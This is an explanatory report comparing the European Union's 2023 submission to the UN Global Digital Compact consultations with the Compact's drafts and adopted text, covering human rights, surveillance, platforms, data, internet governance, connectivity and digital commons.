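# The European Union's 2023 submission to the UN Global Digital Compact consultations

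## What is the EU's submission, and how was it made?

The *European Union contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (the submission) is a 25-page position paper that the European Union (2023) sent to the United Nations in March 2023 on behalf of itself and its 27 member states. The UN was then collecting views on a planned agreement about digital technology, the Global Digital Compact (the Compact). The submission covers internet access and governance, data, human rights, harmful content, artificial intelligence and digital commons (resources, such as open-source software, that a community creates and shares). On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Compact as the first annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future.

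Much of the submission's general language has a counterpart in the adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, but its most specific requests mostly do not. For example, the EU's principles included human oversight of technology and respect for human rights, and both appear in the Compact's opening paragraphs. The EU also wanted the Compact to deal with lethal autonomous weapons, but the same paragraphs limit it to "the non-military domain".

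### The UN process

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states promised to cooperate better on digital matters and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations. He responded in September 2021 with a long report, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). In one paragraph, he proposed a Global Digital Compact of "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". He suggested that these principles might include connecting people who were still offline, avoiding fragmentation of the internet, giving people options about how their data is used, applying human rights online, and introducing accountability for discrimination and misleading content. He listed AI regulation last, as something the Compact "could also promote".

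Guterres wanted governments, companies and civil society to work on the Compact together. This is the *multistakeholder* model, in which governments share decisions with companies, civil society, engineers and academics. Under *intergovernmental* (or multilateral) governance, states decide alone. The Compact process had elements of both, since anyone could send in views but only states negotiated and adopted the text.

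The office of the UN's technology envoy ran the open part through an online form. Its instructions, the United Nations' *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), turned Guterres's suggestions into seven themes:

- internet access for everyone, schools included
- keeping the internet from splitting into separate networks
- data protection
- human rights on the internet
- accountability for discriminatory or misleading content
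- regulation of AI
- digital commons, treated as a public good for the whole world

For each theme the form had room for "core principles", which everyone should follow, and "key commitments", which would put the principles into practice. A commitment could be something the respondent thought others should do, or something the respondent had already promised to do. Respondents could skip themes or add new ones, and they had until 30 April 2023. (The guide still gave September 2023 as the date of the summit that would adopt the Compact. The General Assembly had by then settled on 2024, and the EU's paper has the right year.)

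The UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden co-facilitated the talks in 2023, and those of Sweden and Zambia did so in 2024. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, lists eight thematic meetings between March and June 2023. They followed the UN's themes fairly closely, with additional meetings on digital trust and security and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The EU also took part in the meetings. On 14 June 2023, for instance, it presented its views on digital commons in a speech that its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), published as *EU Statement* (2023).

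In May 2023, Guterres published a policy brief with more concrete ideas, including an advisory mechanism on digital human rights, a high-level advisory body on AI and a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum. The EU could not have responded to these proposals in its paper, which it had finished in March.

The co-facilitators published an outline in February 2024 and a "zero draft", the first full text, on 1 April. Digital Watch records that the zero draft already contained a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. States reviewed it in readings scheduled for 5 April, 2 May and 16 May. According to EuroDIG (2024), a European forum on internet governance, a first revision came out on 15 May. A second followed on 26 June.

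In the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), human oversight of technology was to "put sustainable development at the centre" and "enable the full enjoyment of human rights". In the final text, oversight should "advance" both. The final text also contains a sentence limited to the non-military domain, a limit missing from the June version of that sentence. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, lists military uses of technology and cross-border data flows among the issues on which states clashed. The foundation also judges that the human rights language grew vaguer between the zero draft and the fourth revision, which the Assembly adopted.

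States reached agreement late. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that more than ten states broke the "silence procedure" by objecting before the deadline after which the text would have counted as agreed. When the summit opened on 22 September, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN shall not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. According to a United Nations news report (2024), the sponsors also sought to give primacy to intergovernmental deliberation, which would have played down the role of civil society and business.

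The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, responded by moving that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The Assembly passed the motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. The UN's account of the meeting, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, lists the seven as Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan and Syria. China abstained. The 143 votes were therefore for setting Russia's amendment aside, and there is no recorded vote on the Compact itself. Mexico seconded the motion, but its representative told the Assembly that Mexico too had hoped to propose amendments, so adoption without a vote does not show that every state was content.

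### How the EU agreed on one text

The United Nations Working Party handled the work in Brussels. It is a group of member-state diplomats within the Council of the EU, the institution that represents the national governments. The working party agreed on the text on 8 March 2023, and the Council's secretariat circulated it two days later as document 7211/23, titled *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (Council of the European Union, 2023). On 14 March the Political and Security Committee, whose members are national ambassadors dealing with foreign and security policy, endorsed the agreement. Another note of that date, also titled *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), invited the member states' ambassadors to the EU to confirm the text and recommend that the Council approve it. The secretariat filed the note as an "I/A" item, which means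 it expected the item to pass without debate.

The paper's text suggests that officials wrote the chapters as separate briefs and joined them afterwards, though it doesn't prove this. A request that nobody use the internet to undermine elections appears in two chapters in nearly the same words, as does a passage on the COVID-19 pandemic. A stray link in the fifth chapter leads to an internal EEAS folder called "EU contribution fiches".

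A single text matters to the EU because it has an unusual position in the UN General Assembly, a body of states to which it belongs only as an observer. The Assembly's *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011) gave it enhanced observer rights. Its representatives may speak early in debates, among those of the major groups, and may circulate documents. They may also present proposals and amendments orally if the EU's member states have agreed on them, but the Assembly votes on such a proposal only when a UN member asks for it. The EU cannot vote, co-sponsor resolutions or put forward candidates, but it can present a position backed by 27 voting members, and sometimes more. When the EU's ambassador to the UN, Stavros Lambrinidis, spoke on the Compact on 12 February 2024, eight other countries aligned themselves with the speech, according to the EEAS's *EU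 Statement* (2024). Five of them were candidates for EU membership.

### What legal force the two texts have

The submission records what the EU wanted from the Compact and does not legally bind the UN or the EU. The Compact itself is a set of political commitments in an annex to a General Assembly resolution. Governments can hold one another to it in debate, but no court can enforce it as it could a treaty.

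Some press reports wrongly use treaty terms for the Compact and the Pact for the Future. Stieffatre (2024), in *EU signs "Global Digital Compact" at UN Summit*, wrote that the EU "ratified" the Compact on 23 September 2024, while also calling it non-binding. Agence Europe's *EU backs 'Pact for the Future'* (2024), from the same news agency, reported that 193 countries had "signed" the Pact. Neither verb is accurate, because states sign and ratify treaties, and this was a resolution. The Assembly adopted it on 22 September, the day before the supposed ratification. The EU, as an observer, had no part in the formal decision, but Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, pledged its support for the Pact that day. The UN also opened the Compact for "endorsement" that month, according to the timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* web page, but endorsement does not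 make it a treaty.

### What the document looks like

The submission has a short introduction and eight chapters. Seven take their titles from the UN's themes. The EU added the eighth, "Trusted connectivity", in response to the form's invitation to raise further issues. It covers the security and financing of networks, and much of it draws on Global Gateway, the EU's programme for investing in infrastructure abroad. In this chapter, the EU also asked countries to choose network suppliers based on risk assessments that include "non-technical factors".

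Each chapter sets out core principles and key commitments, as the UN had requested, and ends with a list of "Key EU documents". In these lists and much of the text above them, the EU presents its own laws and programmes as models, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the AI Act, which was then still a draft.

The paper is harder to assess than its tidy layout suggests because the EU often described its own policy where a reader might look for a request to the UN. The form allowed this by letting respondents offer their existing promises as commitments. The commitments in the data chapter mostly summarise EU law, with one demand, that the Compact have "a strong focus on the protection of personal and non-personal data". The chapter on internet fragmentation, by contrast, lists what the Compact should promote. A fair comparison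 with the adopted text has to start from requests like these, where the EU wrote that it "expects" something of the Compact or that the Compact "should" do something.

The European Union cited international human rights instruments as the basis for its submission, along with one text of its own, the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade. The European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission approved the declaration on 15 December 2022, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament, EU Council and European Commission approve joint declaration* reported, less than three months before the working party finished. It covers solidarity and inclusion, freedom of choice, participation in digital public life, safety and sustainability, and puts people at the centre of all of them. Under the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles*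 (2022), which is declaratory and so does not change existing legal rules, the EU should promote the declaration in its dealings with other international organisations. The submission looks like an early example of this, since it lists the declaration as a key document in every chapter except the eighth.

Two terms recur throughout the paper. *Human-centric* is the EU's word for digital policy that puts people and their rights ahead of the interests of states or companies. A *human rights-based approach* applies international human rights law at every stage of a technology's life, which the EU listed as "design, development, deployment, evaluation and use". The EU described this approach as the core of its human-centric vision. The two terms often appear together, and it is not always clear what one adds to the other.

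Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, gave the first term a more pointed political meaning in an EEAS blog post, *Europe's contribution to the UN Global Digital Compact*. He described a contest between digital models. Some centre on the state's ability to control its citizens, others let private companies gather too much power, and the EU's, he said, centres on the individual. The post doesn't link either rival model to a country, but most readers could have inferred China and the United States. The contrast flatters the EU, but it matches requests in the submission, where the EU opposed internet shutdowns and mass surveillance by governments as well as a "data-extractive model" of business.

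### Why a match does not prove influence

An idea that appears in both the submission and the Compact did not necessarily come from the EU. Guterres had named most of the topics in 2021, and the UN's form then set the headings under which everyone wrote. Two civil-society groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and its international counterpart, filed a joint paper in April 2023 under six of the same seven headings (ECNL, *Global Digital Compact*, 2023). The EU also drew on earlier UN work. Its chapter on digital commons cited the Secretary-General's 2020 road map on digital cooperation for the view that open software and open data speed up development.

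By September 2023 the co-facilitators reported "wide support from diverse perspectives" for a Compact based on the UN Charter, the 2030 development agenda and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Digital Watch's summary of their letter. Phrases based on those texts could have come from almost any delegation. Where the EU did influence the outcome, it may have done so in the 2024 negotiations rather than through this paper. Better evidence of this paper's influence would be an unusual request that entered a draft after the EU made it and was absent from earlier UN documents and other submissions.

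## What did the EU ask for on human rights, platforms and data, and what did it get?

The EU asked for a Compact based on human rights law and got one, but without most of the specific protections it had requested. Its requests on these subjects take up chapters three to five of the submission, with a few more on privacy in chapter eight. Several had a fairly close counterpart in the zero draft of April 2024 but a looser one by September, so they need to be compared with the drafts as well as the final text.

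### Human rights

The EU's main request was that the Compact promote a human rights-based approach to every stage of a technology's life, including in the bodies that write international technical standards. It also put this first among the four commitments it proposed in a speech at the UN on 8 May 2023, which the EEAS published.

The adopted Compact comes close to this. Under paragraph 8(c), the Compact is based on international law, including human rights law, and all human rights apply online and offline. In paragraph 22, states commit to upholding human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. Paragraph 23 adds commitments on national legislation, safeguards and remedies. Paragraph 8(i) lists eleven stages of the life cycle, from "pre-design" to decommissioning, including the EU's five.

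But the list probably didn't come from the EU. The second revision, in June 2024, listed only design, development, deployment and use. In July, 35 organisations and two individuals signed ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which urged states to rely on the stages in a March 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI. The final list follows that resolution.

On 1 July 2024 the EU's ambassador told the other delegations that the EU regretted "the weakening of the human rights references" in the second revision, according to the EEAS. He gave one example, an advisory service discussed below. Comparing the drafts turns up others. In June, for instance, the label on the principle in 8(c) changed from "Human rights-based", the EU's own phrase, to "Human rights". The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), from July, had no labels. But the United Nations text of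 June was also stronger in places. It added a commitment to effective oversight and remedies, and another not to restrict the flow of information in ways that breach international law.

The smaller requests in chapters 4 and 5 had mixed results:

| EU position, 2023 | Compact, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Protect children from abuse online | 23(c), 31(b), 31(f): child-safety laws and policies, and reviews of what platforms do |
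| Combat online gender-based violence | 8(d), 30, 31(e): a general commitment, plus methods to measure and counter it |
| Teach media and information literacy | 35(a): training curricula |
| Support quality journalism and journalists' safety online | 35(b): support for journalists, with no mention of their safety |
| Refrain from using the internet to undermine elections | 34: a promise to protect democratic processes, but none to refrain |
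| Address terrorist content, including its removal | No counterpart |
| End discrimination, including by sexual orientation and gender identity | 22: "all forms of discrimination", with no grounds listed |
| Protect human rights defenders | No counterpart |

The last three were already missing from the zero draft, so they weren't cut during the 2024 negotiations. The EU had asked for them with different degrees of firmness. It wrote that the Compact "should" deal with terrorist content, which EU law requires hosting services to remove within one hour of an order from a member state. On human rights defenders, it mostly described the training and emergency help it funds. It included sexual orientation and gender identity in its lists of grounds for non-discrimination. Many UN members reject that language, which may be why the co-facilitators left it out.

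### Surveillance and encryption

The EU wanted the Compact to protect end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. This protection had to be "consistent with the protection of public safety" and with applicable law, and the public safety condition leaves some room for police access. The EU also expected the Compact to address "arbitrary and mass surveillance" and to ensure that governments obtain personal data only on a legal basis and in line with human rights law.

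The zero draft would have committed states to keeping laws on surveillance and encryption consistent with international standards "on privacy, freedom of expression, due process" and access to information. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, welcomed this in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), but wanted states also to promote encryption and anonymity, as the UN Human Rights Council had urged in a 2023 resolution. The next draft, the United Nations revision of May 2024, required only that such laws be "in compliance with international law". That wording remains in paragraph 31(d) of the Compact, which mentions neither mass surveillance nor end-to-end encryption.

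The significance of the cut is debatable. International law includes the treaties that protect privacy, so governments that have joined them still have the same obligations to their citizens. But it also includes rules on sovereignty and non-intervention, which governments often cite against outside criticism, and the shorter clause gives critics no specific standard to quote. The ECNL brief called on states to refrain from mass surveillance and to ensure that targeted surveillance met tests of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports that civil society still criticised the absence of those tests after adoption.

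Some campaigners were happier. In the CIVICUS Lens interview *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, one welcomed the Compact's mention of "the need for strong encryption". That is a generous reading, since paragraph 31(d) mentions encryption only as an area where laws must comply with international law.

### The advisory service, draft by draft

The proposal for a UN advisory service was loosened in the same way. In his policy brief of May 2023, which came too late for the EU's paper, Guterres suggested that the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) should advise governments and companies on technology. According to a summary by the Geneva Centre (2024), a human rights organisation, OHCHR told the Human Rights Council that such advice was urgently needed, for example when legislators draft laws, but that requests for it came in ad hoc.

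The EU backed the idea on 12 February 2024, in the speech published by the EEAS. Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic raised it later that month, as Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) records. The wording then changed with almost every draft. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) sets the first three versions side by side:

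- In April, states would "request" a proposal from the Secretary-General for establishing a UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service.
- In May, they would "support" his call for the service, with voluntary funding.
- In June, they would merely "take note" of OHCHR's ongoing efforts, including the creation of the service "within existing resources".

This last version led the EU to ask for stronger language on 1 July, when its ambassador called the service "a much-needed tool". In paragraph 24 of the Compact, states "acknowledge" OHCHR's efforts to give advice "through an advisory service on human rights in the digital space", within its existing mandate and with voluntary resources. The text no longer includes the service's formal name or any decision to establish it. The funding clause is arguably better than June's, because OHCHR can raise money from donors instead of stretching its budget,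 but the service then depends on those donors.

The UN's progress page, *Objective 3.2*, supports this. OHCHR planned to pilot advice on a narrow range of topics in 2025 and expand it in 2026, "subject to available resources". The only milestone marked complete is a side event that OHCHR held with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

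### Who wanted different rights language?

At the February consultation, the EU and nine individual countries, including Canada, Costa Rica, New Zealand, Paraguay and Ukraine, wanted human rights to run through the whole Compact, according to Digital Watch. None of the nine is in Africa or Asia. Disagreement went well beyond the rights chapter. When states broke the silence procedure on the third revision in July, their objections affected 35 paragraphs, including some of the principles and objectives, according to International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

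Russia did not block the adoption of the Pact and the Compact, but it dissociated itself from the consensus on both. Its permanent mission to the UN complained of "non-consensual elements" that could damage the foundations of the UN's work. Elena Zinovieva, a professor at MGIMO University in Moscow, argued in more detail that the Compact gives too much weight to a Western interpretation of human rights and to non-state actors, and that it ignores state sovereignty. The claim about sovereignty is overstated, because even under the zero draft, states were to implement the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities".

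*UN avoids surrendering the internet to Russia and China for now*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes the result much as Zinovieva does but approves of it. It calls the inclusion of human rights law as a core principle a victory for the Western approach, and notes that Argentina dissociated itself too. "Victory" seems a bit strong, because the EU and its allies kept a principle that was in the Compact from the first draft. The Human Rights Council had already affirmed in 2012 that people's offline rights also apply online.

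### Platforms and disinformation

The EU's model for platforms was its Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights, public health and safety, take steps to reduce them, and submit to an independent audit. They must also give authorities and researchers access to their data, including data about their algorithms. If they fail to comply, the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The DSA also bars governments from forcing a service to monitor everything people post.

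The EU wanted the Compact to ensure that the responsibilities of platforms, "especially very large online platforms", are well defined. It offered the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a source of best practices to share, but did not ask the UN to copy it.

The Compact includes measures similar to some in the DSA, but does not make them mandatory. In paragraph 32(b), states "call on" technology companies to develop accountability frameworks, in consultation with governments and others, that define responsibilities and include "auditable public reports". The DSA goes further by requiring the audits themselves. In paragraph 36(b), states call on platforms to give researchers access to data, with safeguards for privacy, and in paragraph 25 they make a similar call for human rights impact assessments. Companies that ignore these calls face no UN penalty, since the Compact does not legally bind even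 the states that adopted it.

In the April draft, states would have undertaken to "establish reporting mechanisms" through which users could report violations of platforms' policies. The May draft changed the verb, so that states would only call on social media platforms to do this. The Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) lists the change as slightly weaker language in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact*. The alliance also pointed to a gain in the May draft, a new reference to users' informed consent.

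The EU's most original proposal on disinformation was a set of international principles on "information manipulation and interference", a term that covers coordinated campaigns as well as false statements. Signatories would volunteer for specific measures and accept regular monitoring. They could, for instance, stop disinformation from earning advertising money, disclose who pays for political advertising, work with fact-checkers, or let researchers see their data. This resembles the EU's own Code of Practice on Disinformation, which the submission lists as a key document. The EU repeated the proposal in a speech at the UN on 25 May 2023. The EEAS text of the speech adds that companies, media, academics and civil society should take part alongside public authorities.

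The Compact contains no such principles. States promise in paragraph 34 to cooperate against disinformation and hate speech, and in 31(a) to adopt common standards and guidelines for online safety, but nobody has to sign up to specific measures or report on them. Two measures on the EU's list, researchers' access to data and algorithmic transparency, do have clear counterparts, but only as requests to companies. On transparency, states call on platforms in paragraph 36(a) to be more open about their systems, including the algorithms that recommend content. The EU had itself proposed a voluntary scheme, so the Compact falls short of that proposal more by lacking monitoring than by lacking legal force.

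On this chapter, rights groups worried instead that governments would use the fight against harmful content to censor. Global Partners Digital asked for online harms to be described in terms from international standards, and for responses to meet the same legal tests as restrictions on speech. The EU had likewise written that any limits on expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The zero draft said states would counter disinformation consistently with "human rights and freedom of expression". By June the standard had become "international law", which had applied to encryption since May, and paragraph 34 still uses it.

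### Data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people rights over their data and limits what organisations may do with it. The EU wrote that countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas had passed similar laws, and that it would "inspire" others to do the same.

Paragraph 35(b) of the United Nations zero draft named the GDPR, and would have had states draw on it and on an African Union convention for laws that give people control over their data. This is about the clearest sign of EU influence in the drafts, although the GDPR is well known enough that others could have suggested it. The reference disappeared in May, after a few weeks, but some of the substance stayed. In paragraph 39(c) of the Compact, states commit to enabling people to give and withdraw consent to the use of their data. Paragraph 39(d), on handling data only for "necessary, explicit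 and legitimate purposes", is close to the GDPR's rule that organisations collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes".

*Data free flow with trust* had a similar history. Japan introduced the phrase in 2019 for the idea that data should cross borders freely if people can rely on its protection. The EU supported it provided that governments keep the power to regulate the flows. The zero draft named the concept and included a commitment to "implement" it. Paragraphs 46 and 47 of the Compact are softer, saying that states will look for ways to let data "flow with trust" and will consult on how their rules differ. This probably suits the EU well enough, since paragraph 46 also requires respect for data protection safeguards and applicable legal frameworks.

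The Compact barely reflects two of the EU's other ideas. The EU offered as an example for others a rule in its then-proposed Data Act that would require cloud companies to protect EU customers' non-personal data, such as readings from factory machines, from unlawful access by foreign authorities. The Compact has nothing so specific. The EU also opposed a "data-extractive model", especially in emerging markets. The submission doesn't define the term, but it seems to mean that companies collect data in poorer countries and take the profits elsewhere. The nearest counterpart in the Compact is paragraph 8(f), on tackling "concentrations of technological capacity and market power". That principle was added in May, after Global Partners Digital had criticised the zero draft for neglecting market dominance.

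The EU had more success in blocking a proposal for UN talks on data governance, which it had not foreseen in its 2023 paper. Under paragraph 44 of the May revision, the General Assembly would have begun talks in its 2024–25 session on a "framework for international data governance", aiming for consensus by 2030 on common standards for collecting, using and transferring data. The EU already has such standards in law, and a framework negotiated among all governments could have produced weaker or conflicting ones. The EU also objected generally to UN structures that sideline non-governmental participants.

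The June revision postponed the talks and tied them to a multistakeholder dialogue at the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body that follows up on earlier digital summits. On 1 July, the EU welcomed the link but said it "cannot support an intergovernmental framework in that critical space", the EEAS reported. Denmark aligned itself with the EU and also praised the link in its speech, *Ambassadorial-level GDC meeting on rev2* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark).

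In paragraph 48 of the Compact, states moved further toward the EU's position. They dropped the plan to appoint co-facilitators for General Assembly talks and asked the CSTD to set up a working group for a multistakeholder dialogue on data governance. The group is to report by the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. It may recommend principles, ways to make national data systems work together, and ways to share the benefits of data. Under paragraph 49, states will then continue the discussion at the UN, so governments that want a framework can still raise it there.

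## What did the EU want for the internet and its governance, and what did it get?

The EU mainly wanted to keep the internet's existing governance, and it largely succeeded. The Compact endorses the multistakeholder model and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and commits states not to shut down the internet. The EU had less success with requests that would have constrained network operators or equipment suppliers.

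### Who should govern the internet?

The EU wanted the Compact to strengthen the existing bodies involved in governing the internet, none of which runs it alone. Engineers agree on technical protocols in open standards organisations, and ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates the domain name system. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting open to anyone, discusses policy but takes no binding decisions.

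In the *EU Statement -- Global Digital Compact*, delivered at a UN meeting on 13 April 2023, the European Union's delegate argued that the multistakeholder model best allows decisions by consensus, "whereby no actor is dominant". She also warned that some governments and private actors had abused the openness of internet governance "to advance a closed vision".

Her example of success was the US government's handover of its oversight role in 2016. ICANN keeps the central records of domain names and numerical addresses, a task known as the IANA functions, and until then it did so under a contract with the US government. Oversight passed to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, users and governments. The example supports the EU's case, since no other government took over the American role. But it also shows that one government had a special position for most of the internet's history.

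That position was one reason other governments wanted a larger role, which they argued for at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held by the UN in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit's final document, the Tunis Agenda, called for *enhanced cooperation* to let governments, "on an equal footing", carry out their responsibilities for international public policy on the internet, but not for day-to-day technical matters. Each side can cite the document because it also led to the creation of the IGF.

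Developing countries have pressed for enhanced cooperation ever since. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a summary of a UN meeting, describes enhanced cooperation as still undefined and unimplemented. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that during a 2025 review of WSIS, members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, argued that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect everyone else.

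This is a serious objection to the EU's claim that no actor dominates, because a meeting can be open to all and still favour those who can afford to send experts. An intergovernmental body at least gives each country a seat, but that seat goes to the government, which may itself be censoring the internet at home. The FOC Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), written by outside advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, adds the practical concern that UN delegations in New York tend to consist of generalist diplomats. It describes the setting there as "highly politicised, state-centred".

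The EU has dealt with enhanced cooperation by reinterpreting it. The Tunis Agenda called for an equal footing for governments. In a July 2025 reply to a UN questionnaire, the European Union (2025) wrote that enhanced cooperation should take place "on equal footing" among governments, companies, civil society, academics, engineers and international organisations.

Paragraph 27 of the Compact accommodates both sides. States recognise that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and reaffirm that it should follow the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The equivalent paragraph in the July 2024 draft called governance only "global in nature" and did not mention enhanced cooperation. The references to "multi-stakeholder" governance and "enhanced cooperation" were both added later, which suggests a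 trade. The paragraph also provides for everyone to be involved "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase that governments can read as reserving public policy for themselves.

The EU was not certain to get its side of this bargain. According to CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates*, the zero draft did not recognise the technical community, the people and organisations that operate the internet's core infrastructure. Paragraph 27 of the final text does recognise it. *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024), by CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, counts the Compact among the documents that reconfirm the multistakeholder model.

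The EU also did fairly well on the IGF. It had called the forum "the premier independent forum for multistakeholder input" and wanted it to become more incisive, inclusive and sustainable. Paragraph 28 of the Compact recognises the IGF as "the primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues", where an earlier draft had called it "a key" platform. "Primary" is close to "premier", but the Compact omits "independent", which overstated the autonomy of a forum whose secretariat sits inside a UN department. The Compact's description also confines the IGF to internet governance, whereas the EU had wanted it to contribute to the Compact and other digital initiatives as well.

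### An open and unfragmented internet

The European Union distinguished four ways in which the internet could fragment, and proposed a remedy for each:

- **Technical:** networks stop working together, for example because countries adopt incompatible protocols. The EU wanted the existing multistakeholder institutions to keep developing the standards.
- **Governance:** rival institutions make decisions about the same network. The remedy was to protect the current bodies and keep the internet's fundamentals "out of geopolitics".
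- **Commercial:** business practices divide the network in ways that could affect its architecture. Here the EU called for open, fair and contestable digital markets.
- **User experience:** the network still works, but what people can see or do depends on where they live. The EU wanted laws and government practices to promote and protect human rights.

The last of these is awkward for the EU, whose own rules on privacy and illegal content make the internet somewhat different for Europeans than for other people. But its remedy allows countries to have different rules as long as those rules respect human rights. That would rule out blocking opposition websites but could allow a government to remove terrorist propaganda under proper safeguards.

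In paragraph 29 of the Compact, states commit to cooperating with all stakeholders to prevent, identify and address risks of fragmentation. The text doesn't define fragmentation or separate its four kinds. A government could therefore interpret the commitment as a promise to keep its cables and protocols compatible with everyone else's, and continue to filter what its citizens read.

The Compact also kept only part of the EU's recurring description of the internet. The submission's introduction calls for an "open, stable, free, inclusive, global, interoperable, reliable, secure and sustainable" internet, and later chapters replace "sustainable" with "green". Paragraph 26 of the Compact keeps five of these nine adjectives: open, global, interoperable, stable and secure. Paragraph 29(a) adds "reliable". The Compact uses "inclusive" and "sustainable" to describe other things, such as the digital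 future that states want.

The most significant omission is the word "free". Guterres had used it in his 2021 proposal, and Digital Watch recorded that the EU was still asking for a "neutral, free" internet in February 2024. The word returned the next year in the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded the UN's review of WSIS. In it, states stress the importance of "universal, free, open" access to the internet. So UN members can collectively accept the word, at least when it describes access.

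The EU was more successful on shutdowns. Governments sometimes cut off the internet during protests, elections or school exams, and the EU wanted the Compact to promote "refraining from internet shutdowns or degrading internet access". In paragraph 29(d), states commit to refrain from shutdowns and from measures targeting internet access. An earlier draft had also required any restrictions to be legal, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

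The loss of such tests weakened the Compact's language on surveillance, but it may have strengthened this commitment. A clause that regulates restrictions implies that some are acceptable, whereas the final wording has no exception for a government to invoke. The Assembly repeated the commitment in its 2025 outcome document.

*Net neutrality* is the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular services without good reason. The EU called it "a key issue to be maintained and protected" and expected the Compact to commit to a neutral internet, but the Compact contains no such commitment. Paragraph 29(d) applies to states and concerns access to the internet, so it would not cover a telephone company that slowed down a competitor's video service.

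The Compact also doesn't take up the EU's request to choose network suppliers partly on "non-technical factors". The submission doesn't define these, but in EU policy on 5G mobile networks they include the risk that a foreign government could interfere with a supplier. Such tests have mostly counted against Chinese manufacturers, so China would probably have resisted the idea. Paragraph 11 commits states to investing in resilient infrastructure and secure coverage but gives no guidance on whose equipment to buy.

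### Connecting people and schools

Access caused much less disagreement. The EU said 2.7 billion people were offline, most of them women and girls in low- and middle-income countries, and wanted everyone to have affordable, secure and high-quality access. In paragraph 10 of the Compact, states commit to connecting everyone to the internet. Paragraph 11 sets a 2030 deadline for a list of measures, including new ways of financing connections for the 2.6 billion people then offline.

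Several of these measures resemble the EU's requests. The EU wanted global indicators to monitor progress, and states promise to finalise targets and indicators for "meaningful" connectivity, meaning a connection good and cheap enough to be useful. The EU also wanted every school online and backed Giga, a joint project of two UN agencies, UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Paragraph 11 also builds on Giga and adds hospitals. But Giga was already part of the UN system, so its inclusion is weak evidence of European influence.

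The EU also suggested that the Compact could use the EU's own 2030 goals for digital skills, businesses, infrastructure and public services. The Compact has commitments on some of these subjects but doesn't adopt the EU's programme. It also leaves out a "mobile first" right to deal with public authorities, under which people could use a phone to prove who they are.

Financing was harder to agree on. The submission recommends a mix of private investment and public money, and promises EU financing on terms that limit the risk of debt distress. The Compact likewise relies on partnerships and "blended" finance, in which public funds help attract private investors. This didn't satisfy the G77, which sought new funding mechanisms in the 2025 review. Global Partners Digital reports that the United States opposed them and the EU preferred to coordinate existing sources of funding. States settled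 on an ITU-led task force to assess the gaps.

By then, 74 per cent of the world's population was using the internet, according to ITU figures in the UN General Assembly document. In low-income countries the share was 23 per cent. The Assembly reaffirmed the goal of connecting every school by 2030.

### From digital commons to digital public goods

The seventh chapter of the submission concerns digital commons, the resources that a community creates and shares. The EU specified that contributions and governance must not be "centralized in the hands of one or a few entities only". It considered that most open-source software, open standards and open data qualify. It argued that digital commons bring economic benefits because others can reuse or improve what one region builds. A European Commission study predicted that 10 per cent more contributions to open-source code would add 0.4 to 0.6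 per cent to the EU's GDP each year.

Paragraphs 14 to 17 of the Compact are about *digital public goods* rather than digital commons. This was the UN's established term, and the EU often used the two interchangeably. They overlap, but the Compact defines digital public goods as open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that respect privacy and meet other legal and technical standards. A company could write an open-source program alone, control every change to it and still offer it as a digital public good, but it would not be a commons under the EU's definition because nobody else would have a say.

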